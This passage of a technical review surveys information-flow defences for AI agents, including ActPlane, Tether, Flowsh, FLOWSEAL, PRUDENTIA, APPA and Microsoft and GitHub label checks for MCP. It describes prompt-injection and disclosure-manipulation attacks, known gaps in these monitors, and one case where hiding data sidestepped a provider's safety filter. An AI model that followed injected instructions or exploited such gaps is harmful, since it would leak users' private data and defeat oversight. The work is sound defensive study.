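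The test also used an attack that was poorly suited to memory. When the researchers removed the flow checks and let later planners read the stored values directly, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that the attack only weakly tests delayed poisoning. The results therefore don't show how well the labels would stop an attacker who targets the agent's memory. They do show that an agent can reuse labeled data. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, SPA's later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks on, compared with 95.4% with them off.

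### Shell commands and files

A proxy between an agent and its tools sees each request and reply. This works well for a tool that sends email, but coding agents often use a shell, which can run any program. The proxy may see only a request to run a script, while the script reads ten files, starts other programs and contacts a server. No manifest can list these effects in advance, because they depend on what the script contains.

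Programs must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so these operations can be tracked there. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches labels at this level. It runs checks inside the kernel and carries labels between processes, files and network connections, including those of any programs the agent starts. A rule might forbid sending data from a password file over the network. If the agent breaks a rule, ActPlane can block the operation and return the reason, so that the agent can try a permitted approach.

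A user or operator can load rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot weaken them. The agent can also add rules for itself, which is useful because it has context about the project. Zheng and colleagues studied instruction files from 64 software projects and found that 74% of the rules observable in system activity needed some context, such as which command runs the tests. But an attacker who controls the agent could make it write useless rules, so only the rules loaded beforehand provide security.

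On a benchmark drawn from these projects, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included filters on tool calls and a version of FIDES that tracked only tool calls. It added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks and up to 8.4% when compiling an operating system kernel. Many of the projects' rules concern good practice, such as running tests before saving a change, so the benchmark does not mainly measure leaks. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior that occurred without it.

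ActPlane doesn't inspect what files contain, and a rule that names a particular program won't match another program that does the same job. Rules about files and network connections are more robust, because any program has to use them.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), developed at Google DeepMind, instead handles commands with unpredictable effects by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system and recording its requests to the operating system. It uses these requests to infer simpler actions, such as copying or uploading a file. It holds each network request at a proxy until it has checked the policy. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent, and otherwise it discards them.

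In their example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but must not upload an inventory of the company's servers.

| Command | Inferred action | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Send a public file to GitHub | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy a sensitive file | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Send a sensitive file to GitHub | Refuse | Sensitive |

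The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based on commands or destinations would treat them the same way. Tether refuses the third because the report inherited the inventory's label. Copying the file does not change the agent's context label, since the agent never read the contents.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two sets of coding tasks, changing only the initial labels from task to task. The first set had 199 runs with attacks and 218 without, and the second had 145 with attacks and 1,372 without. Tether blocked every attack they considered in scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in the first set and 5.0% in the second. Some false alarms are unavoidable with this method because Tether treats any script that reads one file and then writes another as having moved data between them, even if the files are unrelated.

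The 100% figure excludes two kinds of attack. The first kind involved background services or databases whose activity Tether can't trace, though it can detect and block contact with them. This is an engineering gap. The second kind broke no rule about the movement of data. The harm came from the meaning of a permitted action, so no amount of tracing would fix this exclusion.

Files raise the same problem as an agent's memory because they remain after the session ends. *Flowsh* notes that ActPlane keeps its labels in kernel data structures and Tether keeps them inside its monitor, and that neither paper explains how a file's label would survive a restart. Flowsh stores the label with the file, in a part of the file system that the agent's commands cannot change. A new session that opens the file therefore inherits its restrictions.

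Flowsh also covers some less obvious routes. It counts every request to a web server as a transfer of data, even one that only fetches a page, because the address can contain private text. It labels file names separately from file contents because names can be private too. If its monitor loses part of the record of what a command opened, Flowsh treats the command as if it may have read any file.

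In a test of Flowsh without human approvals, the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read a malicious instruction. None of 40 attacks succeeded, compared with all 51 in a sandbox that allowed every operation and three of 39 in a sandbox modeled on the settings of a commercial coding agent. This is stronger evidence than most prompt-injection tests provide, because the result doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Tasks took 17–34% longer with Flowsh than in the sandbox that allowed every operation.

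### Agents that don't recognize a disclosure

Some leaks happen through an ordinary, monitored tool because the agent doesn't realize it is disclosing anything. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hold one person's private records while handling requests from other people. The requests contained no injected commands. Some presented the disclosure as shared work on a document. Others led the agent to make edits that revealed which statements about a person were true, or made the request in one place so that the information would appear in another.

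Many defenses against such requests are instructions to the model. One of the strictest told the agent to follow a fixed procedure, in which it verified who was asking and obtained the person's consent. The procedure worked well against attackers who invented authority or faked consent, leaking at most 3.0% of the private items. But it started only if the agent recognized a request for information, and the new attacks prevented this. Shim and colleagues compared it with their own defense, FLOWSEAL, on 105 scenarios, each run three times:

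| How the disclosure happened | Items leaked with the consent procedure | Items leaked with FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Revealed through edits | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separated from the request | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FLOWSEAL places the check outside the agent's model. Protected records carry labels that identify their owners and permitted recipients, and software tracks which records the agent reads. When the agent tries to write or share something, the software looks up the recipient. It allows sharing with trusted recipients and blocks sharing with those on an untrusted list. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't see the conversation that misled the agent.

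Shim and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time, using requests presented as shared work to measure leaks:

| Configuration | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No privacy instructions for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No check outside the agent | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Outside check blocks everything for unknown recipients | 1.3% | 0.0% |
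| Outside check approves everything for unknown recipients | 24.9% | 79.4% |

With fixed rules alone, the agent either completed no tasks or leaked about a quarter of the items. FLOWSEAL's good results therefore depend on the second model's judgment, and its formal guarantee holds only if that model never wrongly answers "safe". Judging safety is a narrower task than the agent's, and the second model did it well, but it sometimes missed paraphrases. It also blocked harmless messages that mentioned a protected record without revealing its contents.

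Agents using FLOWSEAL completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as those using the best of the other defenses (75.9%). FLOWSEAL raised the cost of a run from 9.2 to 10.9 cents and the running time by 37%, partly because agents rewrote blocked messages and tried again. Its larger drawback was that it reduced appropriate sharing. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, agents using FLOWSEAL passed on only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61–86% under the other defenses. They asked for consent less often, so many people with a legitimate need would not have received the information.

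In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, a defense that asked a language model for advice leaked 34.7% of items, and FLOWSEAL leaked none. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it could have missed paraphrased leaks.

Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as using a deterministic policy engine outside the language model to decide whether each call goes ahead. Kolluri and colleagues also describe these checks as deterministic. Shim and colleagues argue instead that FIDES would be vulnerable to their attacks because the language model performs all of its policy enforcement, but they did not test FIDES.

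Whether FIDES would stop these leaks depends on its policy. Once the agent has read a private record, the permitted-flow policy would block it from writing anything derived from its context to a document that the other person can read, however that person had presented the request. The policy could also block edits that reveal which statements are true, if it treats every edit to a shared document as sending data to the document's readers. The trusted action policy alone would protect less, because it would allow the disclosure if the runtime had labeled the other person's request as trusted.

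Even the stricter policy checks only the calls that an agent makes. If someone asks an agent to correct a shared document, and the agent reads a private record and then changes nothing, that person may learn that the document is accurate. The agent makes no editing call for the policy engine to refuse, just as Fenton's monitor had nothing to check when a program skipped an assignment.

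## How much legitimate work and human attention do the checks cost?

A runtime could prevent most leaks by refusing to send anything after an agent has read private data, but then the agent would be of little use. A fair test of a check therefore has to count both the leaks it stops and the ordinary work it refuses or passes to a person for approval.

### The same tasks under different checks

Liu compared several checks on working MCP servers. The test used the unmodified ChainCaps software and a Microsoft server that controls a web browser, on an isolated network. Scripts made the tool calls, so the results don't depend on a language model's behavior. Liu tested 132 combinations of workflow and check and judged each by the files and messages that arrived.

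| Workflow | Per-call permissions | Session budget | Data pipe or sealed read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to an allowed web address | Leak | No leak | No leak |
| Read the secret, then send an unrelated note | Done | Refusal | Done |
| Copy the secret to a permitted private file | Done | Refusal | Done |
| Send a secret that the caller already knows | Leak | No leak | Leak |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leak | Leak | Leak |
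| Write to a file without a grant | No leak | No leak | No leak |

Per-call permissions ignore the content of a call, so a grant for the web address let through both the secret and the unrelated note.

A session budget restricts every outside message after a sensitive read, much as a context label does. This stops the secret from being copied out, but the runtime can't distinguish the secret from a note written afterwards, so it refuses both. ChainCaps's own policy gave the same results. The runtime refused the private copy for a different reason, which is that the policy in this test permitted no private destination. ChainCaps budgets can name particular folders, so a more detailed policy might have allowed that copy.

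A data pipe or a sealed read restricts only the handle, not the whole session. The runtime blocks the secret from going to the web address but allows the note, because the note doesn't come from the handle. A caller that already knows the secret can still send it as an ordinary argument. The session budget stopped this only because it blocked all outside messages after a sensitive read, so it would presumably allow the same message in a session without such a read.

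The results for data pipes assume that the agent uses the handle, and only a sealed read enforces this. Handles suit agents that mostly move data between systems, because they block little of that legitimate work. An agent that must read the data to do its job needs something closer to the session budget, and will sometimes be unable to send a harmless note.

Agents also complete fewer legitimate tasks when per-call permissions are too narrow. In Liu's live experiment, with grants limited to a reference solution, the three models completed 60 of 68 attack-free tasks under an access-control list and 59 of 67 under HCP, compared with 68 of 69 without checks.

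Liu then examined 241 refused writes from this and a similar experiment to see whether trivial differences had caused the refusals. Of these, 219 differed in substance from the reference solution, for example by naming a different date or object, and only one was equivalent to it. Accepting other date formats, city names or capitalization would not have changed any decision. To recover the lost work, an administrator would have to write grants that cover other acceptable solutions.

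### How many approvals does an agent need?

A runtime can ask a person about a doubtful call instead of refusing it. Liu's scripted tests combined common MCP safeguards with two extreme approvers. When the approver accepted every request, 11 of 18 attacks succeeded and 24 of 25 legitimate workflows finished. Declining every high-risk request reduced the successful attacks to three, but only 14 workflows finished. Approval is useful only if the person can tell good requests from bad ones, which is easier when there are few requests.

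Kolluri and colleagues proposed two measures of this burden and built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES, to reduce it. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that don't comply with the policy and so need approval. For n tasks with runs τ₁ to τₙ,

approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), over the completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 is the task completion rate (TCR) with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the rate when an agent gets as many approvals as it needs. The approval load counts only successful runs, because agents in failed runs often repeated forbidden calls and a real user would have stopped them. An agent that fails often can therefore have a low approval load, so the load means little without the completion rate.

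Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made information-flow control look more costly than it is. Those studies reported TCR@0 for agents with checks but compared it with TCR@∞ for agents without them. In practice, many products ask the user before every consequential action, so the agent without checks would have needed a person's help. Their results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo show how much the comparison matters:

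| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one | With no limit | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Uses a context label | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

FIDES scores 57.1% and the basic agent 72.3%, which suggests that the checks lower the score by 15 percentage points. But when neither agent may ask for approval, FIDES leads by 22 points. This second comparison is the right one for a company that would otherwise require approval for each action. It is less relevant to a user who has chosen "Always Allow", who already gets the 72.3% without interruptions but also without protection.

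### One endorsement instead of ten approvals

FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies that the runtime enforces, so the planner may open a variable unnecessarily and then need approval for everything else. PRUDENTIA includes the policies in its tool descriptions, and its planner tracks its own context label. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the content and list the calls it plans to make next.

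An agent can also ask the user to endorse untrusted content. Suppose an email from an untrusted source contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential tool call. If the planner opens the email without this endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can make the calls without asking again.

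Whether an agent should ask for endorsement before opening data depends on whether it will later need to make a consequential call. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. Neither requires a consequential call, so PRUDENTIA opened the calendar entries and the email without asking the user to approve anything. Asking for endorsement would have interrupted the user for no benefit.

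Endorsement carries a risk that separate approvals do not. A user who endorses the to-do list also endorses any malicious instruction hidden in the same email, and the agent may then follow it without asking again. With ten separate approvals, the user would at least see each action, though they may not look closely at the tenth after approving nine. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer declassification in the same way because whether private data may leave depends heavily on the situation. They instead ask the user about each call that would send it.

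PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With the older GPT-4o, it completed fewer than FIDES (42.5% versus 50.3%), and its approval load was three times as high. Planning around labels seems to require a fairly capable model.

PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a benchmark of 84 cases in which an agent must post a comment or upvote a post on a simulated GitLab or Reddit site that contains injected instructions. Across four models, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of cases, and it needed an average of one to nearly four approvals. PRUDENTIA needed none, and no attack succeeded. It completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model on both sites, because the injected text no longer distracted the planner. But an agent can upvote a post without reading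 it, so WASP doesn't test the harder case in which the next action depends on untrusted text.

### Will people make good decisions?

These measures assume an ideal approver who accepts every legitimate request and rejects every attack. Real users may be less careful. *Flowsh* cites an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Most of those requests may well be safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean a dangerous request arrives among many routine ones.

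*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a request to email an executive summary doesn't show the user that the figures came from a restricted spreadsheet. Labels could supply that information, but more detail won't necessarily lead to better decisions. The same paper cites research in which showing people an agent's steps helped them find errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

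A runtime can at least request approval less often. Kim and colleagues used GPT-6.2 Sol to test Flowsh on 17 office tasks and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. Each alternative had to request approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

| Defense | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
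| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Sandbox modeled on a commercial agent | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh's task completion rate was 8–10 percentage points lower than that of the most permissive sandbox, but it needed far fewer approvals. In 39 of 45 runs where an attack reached the model, Flowsh's first approval request concerned the attack itself, so the approver had not yet seen a series of harmless requests. Some of the lost work was due to an unrelated design choice, ending every background process when a command finishes, which caused 21 of Flowsh's 86 failures on Terminal-Bench.

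In the office tasks, the remaining approval requests came from tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data. All 24 runs of tasks that used only trusted data or only public data finished without approval. With an approver, Flowsh completed 21 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted and confidential data, and made about 2.5 requests per completed run. With nobody available to approve, it completed only six. An organization could therefore let agents do much of their work unattended, but should expect to supervise tasks that combine strangers' messages with private records.

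Browser agents need more approvals because a click can have almost any effect. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the TCR@k measure to these agents on 28 linked websites built for the purpose. With five recent models, its system completed 67–86% of ordinary tasks and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. Another defense, SOPGuard, needed 0.22 because it requests approval only when data moves from one website to another. But 53–73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, compared with none against SPIDES. A low number of approvals can therefore mean that a system fails to check dangerous actions with the user.

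Hiding data sometimes helped SPIDES complete more tasks. When Claude Opus 5.5's context contained login details or phishing messages, its provider's safety filters sometimes blocked the response. SPIDES avoided some of these blocks by keeping such data out of the main model's context.

### Recovering from a refusal

A context label hampers long tasks most, because each read can add a restriction but never remove one. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss of legitimate work grows with the number of tool calls in a task. The analysis uses no language model, so it measures the policy's effect separately from any particular agent's mistakes.

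*APPA* tries to reduce this loss by giving a blocked agent other ways to continue. In one of its test scenarios, an agent must confirm that an employee's HR record is on file, log a ticket, and email a routine update to the whole company. If the agent reads the record directly, its context label shrinks to the people who may see HR files, so the agent can no longer send the update. The session budget had the same problem with the unrelated note.

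APPA checks a tool's declared label before running the tool, so it can pause the call before the agent reads the record. The agent can then accept the restriction or have the record read in a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that starts with the same label. If the deployer has approved the child's fixed-format answers for release, the parent's label stays the same and the agent can send the update.

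An agent that has already accepted the restriction has fewer options. APPA's designers prove that a call blocked by the label can then go ahead in only two ways:

- someone with the necessary authority approves that exact call
- a trusted tool transforms or classifies the data, for example by removing personal details

If a call is blocked because an earlier step is missing, such as a manager's review, the agent can complete that step and try again. The software searches for every route the policy allows and lists them in the refusal, so the agent can stop trying if the list is empty. An approval may come from a person, a fixed rule or another model. It applies to one call and doesn't change the context label, so the next message needs its own approval.

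On the 20 office scenarios, APPA completed 88–90% of tasks with three models. An unguarded version of the same agent completed 90–92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30–36% of its runs. To find out how much the recovery options contributed, the researchers removed them from the version running GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.0% | 0 |
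| No child branches | 56.5% | 0 |
| No recovery options after a refusal | 35.0% | 0 |

The checks were equally secure in all three cases, so the lost work in the last two rows came from refusals that the agent couldn't get past. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to exercise these features. They also didn't count how many decisions a person would have had to make.

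APPA lost more work on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks. It completed 64–77% of them, while an unprotected agent completed 83–98%. APPA stopped every attack in 720 runs. Part of the difference in completion comes from scoring, because on three tasks APPA often gave a correct short answer that lacked the exact phrase the benchmark required.

### Time, memory and tokens

The checks take very little time. Liu measured 1,000 file copies, each with one read and one write, on the same server with and without HCP. The median copy took 2.28 milliseconds without checks, and HCP added 0.26 milliseconds in one series of measurements and 0.31 in another. An access-control list added at most 0.10 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol took 4.6 seconds to answer a typical request in Liu's other tests, so a user wouldn't notice either delay.

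Memory is a more practical concern. HCP kept every task and more than 10,000 audit entries in memory, so its memory use grew by 7.7 MB over 1,000 workflows, compared with 0.7 MB for the access-control list. At that rate, a million workflows would need several gigabytes. A real deployment would have to move old records elsewhere, which the prototype doesn't do.

Published figures for the delay that ChainCaps adds measure different things. Jiang and colleagues report that their proxy adds a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call. Liu compared the total time for a whole file copy and found that ChainCaps added more than 7 milliseconds. Liu used ChainCaps's own server software, which performs its policy analysis inside the server. A copy involves two calls, which would account for only about 0.26 milliseconds, so most of the difference must come from other work in the server or from the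 test setup. Liu cautions that the larger figure doesn't isolate the time spent on the policy check.

Tracking a shell is slower because the runtime has to find out what each command did. A single command took 412–982 milliseconds in Flowsh, compared with 61–78 in the permissive sandbox. Most of the extra time went into identifying the files the command had read and loading their labels. Flowsh's developers suggest preparing the next sandbox in advance to recover some of this time.

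Planning around the policy also takes more turns and tokens. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks with o4-mini, PRUDENTIA averaged 7.3 turns, compared with 4.4 for FIDES and 3.6 for an agent with only a context label. It also processed more than three times as many input tokens as FIDES, though most were repeated text that the provider could cache. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the price only for GPT-4o, at 3.9 cents per task for PRUDENTIA and 1.7 cents for FIDES. They had not tried to reduce this overhead, and they expect that training a model to follow the planning instructions would shorten the prompts and the runs.

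## Where are these checks built into real agents?

Most of the systems in these tests are research prototypes, but Microsoft and GitHub have begun adding label checks to software that developers can install. Microsoft describes four releases, all available by June 2026:

| Release | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, with an optional setting | Labels the results of tool calls | Enforcement of any policy |
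| GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, with an experimental flag | Keeps a context label and checks calls to selected GitHub tools | Some GitHub tools and all other MCP servers |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | Tracks labels, enforces policies and can hide untrusted data | Agents not written in Python |
| An open-source labeling gateway | Adds labels and policies to servers that lack them | Tools that nobody has configured |

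For each tool, the gateway needs a description of the output format, a Python function that computes the output's labels, and a policy. Microsoft has provided these for selected tools in its own mail and Teams servers.

### Labels in MCP messages

MCP has no dedicated field for labels, so Microsoft puts them in `_meta`, a field for extra information. It holds the labels of the arguments in a tool call and of the returned data in a result. A label can cover the whole call or a single argument, and an argument without its own label inherits the call's label. Clients that don't support labels ignore them and still work. Turning on labels in the GitHub server therefore protects a user only if the client also enforces a policy.

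GitHub's labels have two values for integrity and two for confidentiality. The documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for software written in the Go language, gives the rule for each tool. Some examples show why the visibility of a repository isn't enough to determine the label:

| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
| File in a private repository | Trusted | Private |
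| Issue in a private repository | Untrusted | Private |
| List of a public repository's collaborators | Trusted | Private |
| Releases of a public repository, including a draft | Trusted | Private |
| Security alert in a public repository | Untrusted | Private |

Microsoft's post says that issues from private repositories count as trusted, but GitHub's package marks all issues as untrusted. The stricter rule seems wiser, because a colleague might paste a stranger's email into a private issue. Under that rule, an agent working only on private issues may need more approvals.

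When a search returns both public and private items, the results get a single "private" label because they enter the agent's context together. Separate labels would help only if the client could keep the items apart, as FIDES does with variables. The "private" label also doesn't specify who may read the data, so the client has to look that up when the agent tries to send it.

An early version of the search label had the join backwards and marked the whole result as public if any matching repository was public, so private issues could have been labeled public. The commit history in gokhanarkan (2026), *Add ifc label for issue_read tool*, shows that a reviewer caught the mistake and the developer corrected the rule and added a test. The same change leaves out the label if the server can't determine whether a repository is private. The tool still returns the data, so the client needs a safe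 rule for results without labels.

### One message to a Teams channel

Servers can also publish policies in `_meta`. In Microsoft's example, an agent tries to post a message to a Teams channel saying that the company will announce a new model on Friday. The call as a whole is labeled untrusted, and the message text has its own label naming two permitted readers. If those readers are Ana and Ben, and the channel also includes Carl, posting the message would reveal it to someone its label doesn't permit.

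Microsoft wrote the policy in Rego, a language for rules that software can evaluate. In simplified form:

```
readers = people named in the message text's label
members = people in the channel, according to the Teams server
missing = members − readers

if the call's label is trusted:
    allow
else if missing is empty:
    allow
else if missing contains anyone:
    ask the user, listing the people in missing
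else:
    refuse
```

The policy engine first reads the labels on the call and its text. It then queries the Teams server for the channel's current members, which is allowed because the lookup changes nothing and contacts no outside service. Carl is the only member who isn't a permitted reader, so the user sees a request that identifies him as a new recipient. The final refusal applies if the engine can't determine which members are new recipients, for example because the lookup failed.

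| Context | Channel members | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Ana, Ben | Allow |
| Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Carl | Ask about Carl |
| Trusted | Ana, Ben, Carl | Allow |
| Untrusted | Lookup fails | Refuse |

In a trusted context, the policy allows the message no matter who the members are. Microsoft chose this rule to enforce robust declassification, which means the agent may release data to new readers but a prompt injection can't cause the release. The rule also avoids questioning the user when the agent is probably doing what the user asked.

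The rule doesn't prevent careless disclosure, such as posting the sales figures to a channel that includes Marco. Without the exception for trusted contexts, the agent would have to ask first. Either way, the policy checks only who is in the channel when the message is sent, so someone who joins later may be able to read it.

### Labels in Microsoft Agent Framework

Agent Framework applies similar checks inside the agent's own software. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the framework's security module in May as an experimental feature. A developer labels each data source and states what each sink accepts. The developer can block a tool from running in an untrusted context, or set the highest level of confidentiality it accepts: public, private or user identity, which covers personal details and credentials.

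In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report that contains a hidden instruction to read a password file and post it as a comment. The module lets the agent read the file, which makes the context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the module blocks the comment or asks the user, depending on the configuration.

These three levels are coarser than the reader lists in Costa and colleagues' original FIDES design. Priya's sales figures and Marco's question would both be labelled "private", so the module couldn't distinguish a reply to Priya from one to Marco. ChainCaps's criticism of scalar labels therefore applies better to this module than to the original design.

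Tools without labels are another weakness. According to the announcement, the module treats their output as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation instead gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That is true for integrity, but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, its data counts as public, so the agent can post it anywhere that accepts public data. Developers can change the confidentiality default to private, which would be safer for an agent with access to company records.

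By default, the module hides untrusted results in variables and lets a quarantined model process them. That model can answer a single question but can't hold a longer conversation. Developers can also run the module without blocking anything, to see which calls a policy would have blocked. This is a sensible first step, since a company can measure how much legitimate work the policy would block before enforcing it.

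### Client, gateway or tool server

Copilot CLI and Agent Framework put the check in the client, the software that runs the agent loop. It could instead sit in a gateway between the client and its MCP servers, or in a tool server. Each position gives a different view of the data:

| Position | What it can see | What it misses without help |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The conversation, local tools and results from all servers | Facts held by a server, such as who may read a document |
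| Gateway | Calls and results for every server behind it | Local shell commands and text the user typed |
| Tool server | Its own data, permissions and membership lists | Data the agent read from other servers |

The Teams policy uses information from two of these positions. The client supplies the context label, and the server has the list of channel members. A check in the Teams server alone couldn't detect that the agent had also read a private GitHub file unless the client sent that information with the call.

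Ntousakis (2026) puts the check in a gateway called SAMOS, described in the Brown University master's thesis *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*. The user lists the gateway instead of the real servers in the client's configuration, so every MCP call passes through the gateway. Each tool has one label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to, each either "high" or "low". The gateway also keeps one confidentiality label for the session, which Ntousakis argues is easier than labeling every piece of data.

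The evaluation consists of one case study, the GitHub MCP attack. Reading the planted public issue gives the session a low label. When the agent then tries to read a private repository, SAMOS blocks the call before any private data reaches the model. Agent Framework would allow the read and stop the attempt to publish. Blocking the read is safer if data can leave by a route the gateway doesn't monitor, but it also prevents a programmer's agent from fixing a bug in private code after reading a public report of it.

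SAMOS has no benchmark results, so its effect on other attacks and on legitimate work is unknown. The case study also shows a problem with labeling tools instead of data. The same GitHub tool reads both public and private files, so the gateway can't determine from the tool's name which kind the agent is requesting. Ntousakis suggests having the tool return the repository's confidentiality, or replacing it with separate tools for public and private files. If the confidentiality arrives only with the result, the gateway has to check it before releasing the result.

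MCP has since removed the sessions that SAMOS uses to organize its labels. Alexander (2026) proposed the change in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that the July 28 revision of the protocol dropped the session identifier. A gateway now needs another way to recognize calls from the same agent. If it treated each call as a new session, the label added when the agent read a private file would be gone by the time the agent tried to send an email.

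### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's own gateway tracks labels for each agent. It serves Agentic Workflows, the product involved in the GitLost attack, and at first focused on integrity. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that removes less trusted content before the model reads it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from project members, outside contributors, and people with no history in the project. A maintainer sets the minimum level that content must meet to pass the filter.

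An agent that reviews code can work with merged content alone, but an agent that sorts new bug reports has to read what strangers write. Maintainers can approve individual items for the agent to read with a label, or with a thumbs-up if they have enabled that option. This approval is a form of endorsement, so a maintainer could mistakenly approve an item that contains a hidden instruction. According to GitHub's reference documentation, public repositories accept only members' content and other approved items by default, while private repositories have no automatic filter.

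The software behind the filter consists of a GitHub-specific guard that assigns the labels and a small monitor that compares them without interpreting them. To support another service, such as Slack, developers would write a new guard but keep the same monitor. According to GitHub Next's post, the system tracked confidentiality but didn't yet use it to block anything, so it couldn't prevent leaks between repositories.

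According to GitHub's *MCP Gateway* documentation, output servers now need a list of the confidentiality labels they accept, so a server that accepts data from one private repository can refuse data from another. Workflows in public repositories can also, by default, read from public repositories only. This would prevent the agent in the GitLost attack from reading a private README file, provided the read went through the gateway.

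These protections depend on the configuration. If a workflow may read all repositories, GitHub recommends that the output server accept every label, so comparing labels blocks nothing. A separate check on the destination's visibility is on by default, but administrators can exempt servers from it. GitHub also runs a proxy for its command-line program, because an agent could otherwise use the shell to get content that the MCP filter would remove.

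### Tool annotations as default policies

Writing a policy for every tool takes time, so Microsoft suggests starting with the annotations that some MCP servers already provide. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains, a server can state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside parties. Microsoft turns some of these into rough rules:

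| Annotation | Default policy |
|---|---|
| Read-only and closed-world | Allow |
| Read-only and open-world | Allow only if every argument is public |
| Destructive | Ask the user |

The rule for open-world tools matters because a read-only tool such as a web search can also be a sink. The MCP blog gives the example of a client that skips the confirmation dialog for read-only tools. Without a check on the arguments, an agent could then put private text in a search query.

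Microsoft also suggests default labels. A client can mark results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. It can also assume that every argument to a tool may have influenced the result. These defaults would restrict some harmless data, such as a public web page that a user reads through an authenticated service.

These rules miss some of the most important sinks. A tool that sends email isn't read-only, but its developer may mark it as non-destructive because it only adds a message. The MCP blog recommends that marking for tools that add things without deleting any. None of the three policies then applies, so the client needs a separate rule for sending data. If the developer leaves out the annotations, MCP's defaults treat the tool as destructive and open-world, and under Microsoft's rules the client would ask the user.

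The MCP specification tells clients not to trust annotations unless they trust the server, so these rules are best suited to a company's own tools.

### A standard for labels

SEP-1913, a proposal by developers at GitHub and OpenAI, is the closest thing to a formal MCP standard for labels. According to a summary in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, SEP-1913 would let tool results carry markers for private or sensitive data, which would persist as the agent makes further calls. Different items in a search result could have different markers. A contributor offered the first reference software for SEP-1913 in kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, with data classes for health, personal and financial information and for credentials.

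SEP-1913 was still a draft in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Tool Annotations Charter*. The group discussing it had not decided whether annotations on results belong in the protocol. Microsoft says it will also work with the MCP community on a proposal covering both labels and policies. A shared format would let one client read labels from many servers, but each client would still need its own rules for which servers to trust and what to block.

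Companies may already have suitable labels on their documents. Microsoft says that agents in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, can follow the sensitivity labels and data-loss rules that companies set in Purview, its data-protection product. Reusing these labels could save companies from relabeling everything for agents, though a label such as "confidential" still has to be translated into a list of permitted readers or sinks.

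### Network limits and content filters

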